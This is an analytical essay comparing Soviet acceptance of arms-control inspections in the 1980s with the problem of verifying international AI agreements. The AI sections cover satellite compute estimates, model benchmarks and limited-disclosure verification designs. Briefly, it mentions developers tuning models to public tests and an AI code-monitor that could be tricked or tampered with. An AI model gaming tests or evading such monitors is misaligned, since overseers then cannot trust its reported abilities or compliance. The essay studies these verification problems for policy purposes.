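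There is more evidence that Gorbachev used his power over the military to get a treaty than that he used a treaty to gain that power. In April 1987 he agreed to give up the SS-23, or Oka, a new missile the armed forces were proud of. Akhromeyev normally attended such talks, but later wrote that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had deliberately kept him out of this part of the meeting. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". The next month a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an opportunity to replace Sokolov.

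Civilian leaders could also be secretive. On 16 October 1987 Lev Zaikov chaired a meeting on what to tell the Americans about the Oka. The Soviet Union had tested the missile to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. The papers for the meeting put its real range, with a modification, at up to 600 kilometres and recommended keeping this from the Americans. American stations that tracked test flights could not have discovered this range, because the missile had never flown that far. The Oka was about to be scrapped, so the secret no longer had much military value. But disclosing the range would have shown that the Americans had been right to insist on including the missile in the treaty.

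### A test of American sincerity

For years the United States had demanded inspections that it would not have considered safe at home. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1988 study by Rose Gottemoeller, an arms control specialist, who found that American officials sometimes made such proposals because they expected the Soviets to refuse. The refusal gave the United States the "moral high ground", an advantage Gorbachev could take away by agreeing.

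Gorbachev had already issued a similar challenge over disarmament. In April 1986 he complained to visiting members of Congress that people dismissed his plan to abolish nuclear weapons as propaganda. If it was propaganda, he asked, "why not catch Gorbachev at his word"?

The Americans, rather than the Soviets, retreated on inspection. Once Soviet visits became a real possibility, American officials began to worry about exposing stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. They nicknamed the demand for inspection at any time and place the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections at all. In November 1987, less than a month before the signing, the Americans were still trying to exclude some of their own sites.

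This weakens what had looked like good evidence for the strong form of the satellite argument: Gorbachev offered more verification than the United States was ready to accept. Even a state with very valuable secrets risks little by making an offer that the other side will probably refuse.

Bluffing cannot explain why the Soviet government, even if it enjoyed embarrassing the Americans, admitted so many of their inspectors after the signing. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that in about a year, American inspectors carried out 245 missions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, while Soviet inspectors carried out 97 in the West.

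### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The inspections the Soviet Union finally accepted were less revealing than many it had refused. The Stockholm agreement, for example, limited inspection teams to four people. According to Harahan, its 35 member states carried out only five inspections in total in 1987.

At missile factories, limiting what inspectors could see was a technical problem. The Votkinsk plant, in a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, shipped the permitted SS-25 by rail in a sealed canister much like the one it had used for the banned SS-20. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25. The Americans needed a way to detect this 20-centimetre difference through the canister wall without learning much else about the SS-25.

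In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor a factory from its gates. The laboratory began work on specific designs in 1986 and built a full-scale demonstration site. Under the final treaty, inspectors could not enter the Votkinsk plant. They lived in a compound about 50 yards from the main exit, patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checked traffic as it left:

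1. Infrared beams measured the outline of each vehicle. Those too small to hold a banned missile could go.
2. Soviet officials declared whether a large railcar contained a missile, and the inspectors took measurements to confirm it.
3. A cable pulled the missile's railcar through a building that housed an X-ray source and a detector. This was the CargoScan system.
4. The inspectors used the X-ray image to measure the length and diameter of the second stage, which told them whether the missile was an SS-20.

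Eight times a year the inspectors could also choose a railcar and have the Soviets open the end of the canister inside. This was meant to deter them from hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

CargoScan protected the design of the SS-25 by restricting what the inspectors could image, but they still learned how many SS-25s the factory was making because they watched every one leave. Satellites were a poor guide to production inside a factory, so even under this limited arrangement the Soviet Union was giving the Americans new information.

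Soviet negotiators seem to have wanted the limits as much as the Americans did. Coe and Vaynman credit American experts with the technology and say they had to explain it to their Soviet counterparts. But Soviet negotiators in Geneva proposed letting inspectors use sensors and imaging devices at Votkinsk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, which reproduces a chapter of Harahan's history. Both accounts can be true if American engineers built the equipment and Soviet officials saw it as a way to keep most canisters closed.

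The equipment arrived too late to explain the original change of policy. When the Politburo accepted inspection of troops in August 1986, Sandia was still designing its equipment for factories. A Soviet delegation examined a full-scale model in New Mexico in April 1988, four months after the signing. The first American inspectors reached Votkinsk that July, but CargoScan did not start working until the end of March 1990. For almost 21 months, they relied on visual checks, manual measurements and the occasional open canister. The Soviet government had agreed to a strict limit on what inspectors would learn, but it let them in before the machine that would enforce the limit was ready.

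The delay was partly due to Soviet worries about the machine. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures, the rules for operating it jointly and the storage of its data on magnetic tape. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and Soviet officials would not let the Americans scan it. The railcar stood in a shelter in the American compound until 9 March, when Soviet officials announced they were taking it away. They opened the canister when the American commander asked, but still refused the scan. Two more missiles left the same day without being scanned.

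James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that let scanning begin. Despite American satellites, Soviet officials were still worried about what inspectors might learn about the SS-25. Their willingness to open the canister suggests that they were more worried about the recording than about a brief look inside, perhaps because American analysts could study a recording for years.

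### Timing, sites and reversals

The explanations overlap, but they predict different times for the inspectors' arrival, different places for them to go first and different reasons they might later have been kept out.

| Explanation | When inspection should have begun | What should have opened first | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites had exposed most secrets | In the 1970s | Silos and other fixed bases | Better ways of hiding |
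| Economic pressure and the wish for treaties | From the late 1970s | Whatever a treaty required | Less interest in treaties |
| Removing the Pershing II | After 1983 | Sites linked to intermediate-range missiles | Removal of the Pershing II |
| Less fear of the West | When leaders stopped expecting an attack | Almost anything | Renewed hostility |
| Civilian control of the military | Soon after Gorbachev took power | Places the generals wanted closed | Recovery of the generals' influence |
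| Testing American sincerity | While the Americans expected a refusal | Sites like those the Americans wanted to protect | American acceptance |
| Less revealing inspection | After the mid-1980s | Sites where inspectors' view could be restricted | More intrusive demands |

The explanations that depend on Gorbachev fit the timing best, because he took power 17 months before the Politburo's decision. The Pershing II explanation also fits fairly well. The satellite argument fits worst, although economic pressure fits almost as poorly.

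The choice of sites opened to inspectors suggests that the Soviet leadership mainly wanted treaties. Soviet bases and depots opened because the INF Treaty listed them. Inspectors gained regular access to silos, which satellites had mapped most thoroughly, only under the later treaty on long-range weapons. A desire for civilian control explains the choice poorly, because the biological weapons programme most needed independent oversight, yet Gorbachev denied to Western leaders that it existed. Soviet officials must also still have had some fear of the West, or they would have cared less about CargoScan's recordings.

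Russia's later refusal to admit inspectors is a useful test of what can reverse openness. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed Russia and the United States each to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. In August 2022 Russia declined to resume them, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions made it hard for its inspectors to reach the United States. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases, and said it was absurd for Americans to expect to inspect such bases.

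By the time Moscow stopped accepting inspectors, satellites had improved since 1987 and private companies were selling detailed images of military bases. If good satellites were enough to make Moscow accept inspectors, it would have kept accepting them. Renewed hostility explains the halt much better. One reversal, by a different government during a war, cannot settle why Gorbachev acted as he did, but it does show that governments consider more than the military secrets satellites expose.

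This test does not refute the weak form of the satellite argument, because by 2022 Russian leaders valued the treaty less. Closing the silos to inspectors did little to hide their location, but it stopped the Americans from counting the warheads on individual missiles, which satellites could not do.

With New START due to expire in February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that government and commercial satellite images could help fill the gap left by inspectors (Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, *Remote sensing could help fill void in nuclear inspections, report says*, 2025). SALT I had also used satellites in place of inspectors.

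Satellites therefore explain only a modest part of the Soviet turn. They had already exposed silos and bomber bases, which removed most of the old objection that inspectors would find targets there, and this probably made the inspections agreed in 1991 easier to accept. But satellites do not explain why the change began in 1986, or why it began with troops and then extended to a missile factory. Gorbachev's wish for treaties and his belief that a Western attack was unlikely explain more of the change. He might well have accepted the Stockholm and INF inspections even if American satellites had been much worse.

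## What outsiders can see of a country's AI development

American satellites could count Soviet missile silos because silos were large, immobile and slow to build. The same is true of the biggest data centres, where companies train and run AI models on specialised chips. Private researchers now buy satellite photographs of these data centres and publish what they find. So the first premise of the satellite argument, that remote sensors have already revealed most of what secrecy protects, might seem to apply to AI at least as well as it did to silos.

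The satellite argument applies fairly well to compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Outsiders can estimate the compute at a known site to within a factor of about two, and they can test any model a company releases. They know much less about how a company turns compute into models, or about the models it has not released.

### From cooling fans to chips

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre is a guide to the power used inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres, makes the conversion. Its analysts identify the type of cooling unit in a photograph, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate:

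IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computers. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The next step is:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

The power per chip, which here includes the chip's share of the server and network around it, depends on the type of chip. Photographs don't show the type, so analysts usually infer it from the owner, the date the building opened and the chips the owner was buying shortly before.

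Finally, they multiply the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second. Epoch AI expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple (8-bit) operations per second.

The method has worked well where analysts could check it. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. In other cases the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of those values, so the comparison is not an independent test. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

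Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one kind of cooler for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, far too much for its size. Estimates can also span a wide range when analysts identify everything correctly. For Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, the method gave roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

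### Horinger and Colossus 2

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied the method to one of China's largest AI data centres. Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips, built it at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone had few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged that they probably did not house powerful AI chips and left them out of their analysis. Four finished buildings in the other zones had much more cooling.

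Three of the four seemed to be working. One photograph showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and others showed coloured ghost images around the fans, a sign that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the figures for each building and allows for empty server racks.

| Step | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IT power the cooling could support in four buildings | 286 MW | Satellite photographs and product specifications |
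| The same with 76% of racks filled | about 217 MW | A reported figure for the Horinger area |
| Only the three working buildings | 170 MW | Moving fans, vapour and finished construction |
| Number of chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | IT power and power per chip, with the types inferred from sales estimates |
| Compute | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's disclosures about chip performance |
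| Peak speed | 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second | Published speed of the H100 |

Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Satellites supplied only part of this estimate. Chinese disclosures supplied the occupancy of the racks and the speed of the chips. The number of chips came from sales estimates, and Cottier and Bye checked it by calculating that Horinger would have needed about 11 per cent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. Huawei therefore had enough chips to fill the site, though that is weak evidence that it did. If Chinese companies and officials published less, analysts would still see the cooling towers but would know less about the computing hardware inside the site.

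The largest AI data centre in the world is Colossus 2, which SpaceX built near the original Colossus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its capacity at 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August 2026. Horinger had about 7 per cent of that, or between 3 and 13 per cent counting only the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate. A later Epoch AI figure of 1.475 million for Colossus 2 lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5 per cent. The exact ratio is uncertain and will soon be out of date, but Colossus 2 is almost certainly the bigger site.

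Horinger had 18 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7 per cent of its compute, because Huawei's chips deliver less compute per watt. Anyone who estimated Horinger's compute from power alone, assuming that the two sites used similar chips, would have overestimated it by a factor of about two and a half.

The evidence for Colossus 2 was also better. SpaceX told investors in a filing that the first group of chips there had about 110,000 processors and used about 210 megawatts. This matched photographs from a few weeks earlier, which showed chillers that could support 200 megawatts. American companies disclose a good deal to investors and local authorities. Similarly, the United States was so open in 1955 that Soviet officials already had most of what Eisenhower offered to exchange.

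### The limits of photographs

Photographs are good at exposing false claims about construction. In April 2025 the company building a data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. FAS found that builders had not finished laying the foundations 18 days before the announcement. Aerial photographs of the original Colossus that spring showed 35 gas turbines, although local permits covered only 15. In both cases people already knew where to look and what the owner had promised.

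Finding an unreported site is harder. FAS considers satellite photographs poorly suited to the task because large data centres can look like other big buildings, their equipment varies between companies and countries, and smaller ones may share premises with other businesses. Photographs also do not reliably distinguish AI data centres from others. A lot of cooling equipment is a useful clue because it indicates how much heat the computers produce, but it does not show what they are calculating.

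Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements and earlier research, then uses photographs to find the exact location. When a report placed new Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts recognised them by their resemblance to Amazon's buildings in Indiana. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. It can estimate how much the database is missing because chip sales provide a separate, though also uncertain, total. American analysts had nothing as useful for estimating how many SS-20s were in storage.

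Once a data centre is finished, it changes little on the outside. Cars in the car park suggest that staff are at work, and better thermal cameras may eventually show more about how heavily the computers are being used. But a company can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an existing one (inference). According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to the most advanced models.

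Outsiders may not even know who uses a data center. They know that SpaceX's AI business shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor because the companies announced it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government lacks the information to know how China uses its compute, and recommends rules like those that make banks identify their customers.

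Researchers who study possible AI treaties disagree about how much satellites would help. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, are fairly optimistic about large sites. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training more powerful models. They write that a site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents typically covers a large area and has electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature.

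However, their treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold more than 600 times smaller than the sites they expect satellites to notice. The threshold is this low because they want to ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a total that 10,000 H100s working at half their peak speed would reach in about 28 hours. Scher and colleagues therefore also rely on sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspectors.

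*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives satellites a smaller role. It describes six main ways to verify an agreement: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It includes satellite images only among the "less robust" supplements. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart also preferred to track chips from the factory, partly because secret data centres may be hard to detect.

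These assessments disagree less than they appear to, because Scher and colleagues mostly describe how visible an ordinary large data centre is, while Baker and colleagues want methods that would work against a government determined to cheat. There is little public evidence about the second case, because Epoch AI's database contains only sites that somebody found. Amrom Katz raised the same problem about American reconnaissance in the Cold War. Intelligence agencies can presumably see more than Epoch AI, since they have intercepted communications and human sources as well as photographs, but outsiders cannot judge how much more.

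### Testing the models

Rivals can learn much more about a company's AI from a model it releases than from a photograph of the building where the company trained it. Anyone can give American and Chinese models the same tests and compare the scores. If a model is open-weight, the company also publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so others can run it on their own computers. Users can reach a closed model only through the company's service.

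*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the leading open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched their scores. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Since the leading closed models are American, this is a rough measure of how far China's released models trail American ones. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and by this method it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

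Other tests suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in cybersecurity, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, also from China. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be the better guide.

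Companies' decisions about what to release can distort these comparisons. American companies keep the weights of their best models private. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models and about three months behind Kimi, so an analyst who could test only open-weight models would wrongly conclude that the United States was trailing China.

Adding closed models to the comparison only reduces the problem because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. A released model therefore sets only a minimum for what its developer can do. Americans tracking Soviet missile tests had a similar difficulty with the Oka, which Soviet crews never tested to its full range.

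Tests also reveal little about how a developer made the model. Outsiders can examine published weights, but the weights are not a record of the data and methods that produced them. If a model is closed, outsiders do not have its weights either. They also cannot see how a company uses its unreleased models, for example to speed up its own research, unless an employee, a spy or a hacker tells them.

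### Why compute is a poor guide to capability

Outsiders who know how much compute a country has may still be unable to infer what its hidden models can do. The Chinese data centre at Horinger reached about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, two years after a Google site at Papillion held the world record with about 80,000, according to Epoch AI. Cottier and Bye thought only two other Chinese sites were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China was therefore about two years behind when judged by its largest data centres, but somewhere between three and ten months behind when judged by released models.

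The largest site is a crude measure of a country's compute, because Chinese developers can combine several sites and may use chips elsewhere. But the difference in chip production is even larger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei is not China's only source of chips, but someone who inferred the quality of Chinese models from Chinese hardware would probably have rated them much too low.

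One reason is that algorithms keep improving, so developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that efficiency was rising about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could make up for having one-fourteenth of the compute in about 2.4 years. The measured lag between released models is much shorter, so better algorithms cannot be the whole explanation unless they have improved faster than estimated. Chinese developers may also devote more of their compute to their best models, or learn quickly from what American companies release and publish.

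Better algorithms matter even more to someone watching the same country over time. Suppose a developer needs all of Horinger for three months to train a certain model today. If efficiency triples each year, training the same model in two years will take one-ninth as much compute, or about 9,000 H100-equivalents for three months. That is below the size at which Scher and colleagues expect a site to stand out from above. Or the developer could keep using all of Horinger to train a model that would need nine times as much compute with today's methods, and photographs of the site would look the same.

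The threefold estimate is also two years old. Scher and Thiergart expected progress to speed up if AI systems took over part of the research. A company can install a better algorithm in all its existing data centres without building anything. An outsider may learn of the improvement only when the company publishes it or releases a surprisingly good model.

Outsiders can still learn something from compute, but it seems to be a better guide to which country is ahead than to how far ahead it is or what the leading model can do. Scher and Thiergart point out that the developer with the most compute can get better results from the same algorithms, so it may keep its lead even if improvements spread widely. The United States leads in both compute and released models.

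Silo counts had a similar weakness, because a country could put more warheads on its missiles without building more silos. Outsiders could at least look for signs of the extra warheads in flight tests, but a company can test a new training method entirely indoors.

### Silos, mobile missiles and laboratories

No single Soviet weapon corresponds to AI as a whole, because its parts differ so much in how visible they are.

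| Part of AI development | Closest Soviet case | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Missile silos | Large, fixed and slow to build | A data centre's use can change without any outward sign |
| Chips | SS-20 missiles | Movable, and hard to count in storage | Chip sales give a separate estimate of the total |
| Released models | Missile test flights | Reveal performance, but only a minimum | Anyone can repeat the test |
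| Training runs | Work in biological laboratories | Indoors, with equipment that has other uses | The largest runs need a great deal of power |
| Weights and methods | Warhead designs | Small and easy to keep out of sight | Software can copy weights exactly in any number |

The comparison with missile silos works better for locating a large data centre than for judging how much it adds to a country's strength. A silo could launch one missile at a time, so the number of silos limited the size of a first salvo. The chips in a data centre limit how many operations it can perform, but better algorithms keep increasing what a developer can achieve with the same number of operations.

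The SS-20 missile is a closer match for AI chips. American analysts could count its launchers fairly well but were much less sure how many missiles were in warehouses. Analysts estimating a country's compute have a similar problem with chips outside the large sites they know about. Their task is easier in one respect, because a few companies make most of the chips and their sales leave records. But unlike an SS-20, which was always a weapon, a chip in an unknown building may be doing something harmless.

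In that respect a data centre is more like a Soviet biological laboratory, whose equipment also had peaceful uses. The visitors to Obolensk had to go inside a building to learn what it was for. Scher and colleagues say that anyone inside a data centre would recognise it immediately, but they expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips to find out whether a company is training a model or only running one.

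The comparison with laboratories is also limited because a small germ-warfare laboratory needed no more electricity than many ordinary buildings, while the largest AI training runs use as much power as a town. As long as the best models require runs of that size, a country needs large data centres or many smaller ones to develop them, and satellites will show at least some of the effort. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match today's models, so the development of models at any given level of ability will become harder to detect by satellite, even if the leading developers keep building larger sites.

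The chance that a rival already knows a secret, p in the earlier formula for the value of openness, is therefore high for the location and power supply of a large known data centre. It is lower for the chips inside and for smaller sites, and probably very low for unreleased weights and training methods, unless someone has stolen or leaked them. The first premise was true of Soviet silos, which held a large part of the country's nuclear force. In AI it is true mainly of the buildings and the electricity, while the models become visible only when a company releases them.

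## Whether openness about AI would be cheap or advantageous

In the weak form of the satellite argument, a country loses little by being open because its rival already knows most of what inspectors would see. For AI, this holds only if inspectors can do their work without seeing the models or the methods. A Chinese inspector who confirmed the location of Colossus 2 would learn nothing that Epoch AI has not already published, but once inside the building might learn how American companies train their best models.

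### What an inspector could take away

The American inspectors at Votkinsk watched missiles leave the factory but could not take one with them, whereas an inspector who copied an AI model's weights would have the whole model. A large model's weights fit on a portable hard drive, and the owner would still have the original, so it might not notice the theft.

Training methods are even easier to carry away. An engineer can describe a useful change in a few sentences, so an inspector could learn it in conversation. Soviet officers seem to have worried similarly about letting inspectors talk to their staff.

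A rival could also test a stolen idea with little computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the most valuable information for an inspector might be which ideas had worked in large experiments.

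Inspectors might also see work unrelated to the treaty. Three companies share Colossus 2, and an inspector looking for a banned training run there could see customers' data or the plans of a company not under suspicion. In other data centres, the unrelated work might be military. Scher and colleagues, who want the United States and China to stop developing more powerful models, concede that verification could leak sensitive information. They would accept that risk because they think an unchecked race could end in human extinction.

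### Locations and methods in the formula

The earlier formula for the value of openness, T + (1 − p)(G − V), where T is the gain from a treaty, gives very different results for a data centre's location than for training methods. The numbers are again only illustrative.

| | Location of a large, known data centre | Training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the rival already knows (p) | 0.95 | 0.2 |
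| Gain from correcting an overestimate (G) | 2 | 10 |
| Harm from disclosure (V) | 10 | 100 |
| Expected net loss from disclosure | 0.4 | 72 |
| Net gain if the treaty is worth 20 | +19.6 | −52 |

Confirming a data centre's location does the state almost no harm, though a secret military data centre would be different because its p would be low. Revealing the methods does far more harm than the treaty is worth. If one treaty exposes both, the state suffers both losses but gains T only once, so the small loss from revealing locations does little to make the treaty worthwhile.

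The harm from revealing a method probably shrinks with time. If a rival would have found the same method within six months, a developer loses at most a six-month advantage from a single inspection. But inspectors who were always present would see each new method as it appeared. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors would at first need continuing access to the chips.

A check could also be designed to expose only part of a secret. Suppose inspectors learn a share r of the secret methods, and the harm to the state is proportional to that share. The state's net gain is then 20 − 72r, which is positive as long as r is below about 0.28, although it is hard to say how one would measure a share of a method.

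### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Some of the secrets in an AI company's computers matter directly to national security. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

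Anthropic had been more open about a similar discovery in July 2026. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so V was low. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but a hostile intelligence service would presumably like to know the details.

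A photograph of a data centre would not have revealed these findings, but an inspector who read the computers' records or talked to the researchers might have come across them while checking something else.

This secret will lose much of its value as users move to newer cryptographic standards, which lack the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They also warned that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research. If two companies separately found weaknesses within months, a third developer might too, which raises p. Even so, a government would hardly want foreign inspectors near findings like these before the move is complete.

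### Checking compute without seeing the models

Supporters of AI treaties reply that inspectors may not need to see models or methods. A treaty that limits large training runs mainly requires the parties to know where the chips are and roughly what the chips are used for. CargoScan, which measured one part of a missile through a closed canister, is a precedent for checking a treaty limit without revealing much else.

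The least revealing proposals check where chips are. Servers in known places could send signals to a chip and time its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives over fibre within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its signal, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart note that this can show a chip's general location without giving its exact position. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the method as "Not Invasive" and suggests that the United States could try it while enforcing its export controls, before any treaty needs it. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity.

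Inspectors could also limit what a group of chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text of a model's answers, but not the much larger volume of data that many such groups would have to exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would have to examine the cables and guard the equipment, but would not need to read any code.

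Checking what the chips have actually done is harder. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. It relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. The same data always produce the same hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it. The check would work like this:

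1. The owner declares what the data centre is doing, and all traffic in and out passes through the device.
2. The device computes hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the inspecting state. The owner stores the traffic itself.
3. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the light signals. The owner can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the owner has not altered them.
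4. The inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the owner must send the matching data to a sealed computing facility.
5. Computers in the facility confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the declared work and compare the results. The inspectors learn whether the declaration was true without seeing the data.

If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is:

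1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have about a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who has falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the data centre handles, so the method could work for very large sites.

By June 2026 nobody had built the device. Cankaya and colleagues had a detailed design and a software simulation, and thought a small team of engineers could make a demonstration model in a few months. They concede that an owner could still hide some information in permitted traffic, and they do not expect anyone to prevent this completely. They also assume that the building has no other connection to the outside, and the device could not find undeclared data centres.

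The device would probably protect a model's weights better than its training methods. Stealing the weights requires moving a very large file, which the owner can watch for, while a training method can fit in a short message.

### A test that kept both sides' secrets

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes another, more developed limited-disclosure check, which tests a private model with private questions. The company does not want to hand over its model's weights, and the testers do not want to reveal their questions because the company could train the model to answer them.

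Both sides use a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which the chip encrypts everything held in memory. The enclave produces a signed record of the software it is running, which each side checks against the software they agreed on. They then send in the weights and the questions separately, both encrypted. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, releases the overall scores and shuts down.

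The researchers tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google DeepMind model, on an Nvidia H100. The questions came from a private collection kept by MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI tests, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. This trial protected secrets that both sides cared about, whereas a 2024 trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute used GPT-2, a model too old to need protection, and only five rows of test data.

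The trial was still an easy case, because neither side was a hostile government and Google had already released the model through its own service. The method also depends on the chip maker and the cloud company not conspiring against a user. Google supplied both the model and the cloud in the trial, so the testers had to trust the chip makers not to help it cheat. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have to trust American chip companies in the same way.

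Many other tools were less developed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is based on measurements of the electricity supplied to an Nvidia H200, a far smaller task than monitoring a data centre with a hundred thousand chips. A proposed guard processor would sit beside an AI chip and record its work in encrypted form, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as still requiring research and development. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify an agreement in several largely independent ways, but warn that someone could probably get round the technical methods until they improve.

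Scher and Thiergart suggest that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. For instance, if chips cannot report their own location, inspectors can visit and count them. This is probably right, but it makes the case that openness would expose few secrets much weaker, because the technology was supposed to keep inspectors away from those secrets. The Soviet government admitted inspectors to Votkinsk before CargoScan was ready, but it was protecting the design of only one missile.

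### What the sceptics doubt

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that the difficulties of verification make one another worse. Providing more evidence of compliance usually exposes more secrets. Limiting what inspectors see leaves some doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more inspection.

Daley's historical example is the failed attempt in 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the Americans asked for seven. According to Daley, each government chose its number by making a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, not by scientific calculation. A senator opposed to the treaty would object to a 4 per cent chance of missing a false declaration, even if an engineer may find that acceptable.

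Daley also points out that better AI would help inspectors learn about more than compliance. A record of electricity use might seem harmless when two governments agree to share it, but a later model might extract information about training methods from it. Soviet officials had a similar worry about CargoScan's magnetic tapes. A state estimating V therefore has to allow for the methods of analysis its rival will have in several years, which is much harder than judging what an inspector can see today.

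Compute may also be the wrong thing to limit, because as algorithms improve, a training run below the limit produces a better and better model. Scher therefore argues that a lasting halt must also restrict research. His 28 possible ways to check compliance include interviews with researchers, software that monitors employees, and auditors who work full time inside AI companies. These checks would come very close to the methods that companies most want to protect.

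One of his proposals would reveal less. An AI system would read a company's code and tell inspectors only if it found banned research. But the inspectors would have to be sure the company had shown it all the relevant code, and that nobody had tricked or tampered with the system.

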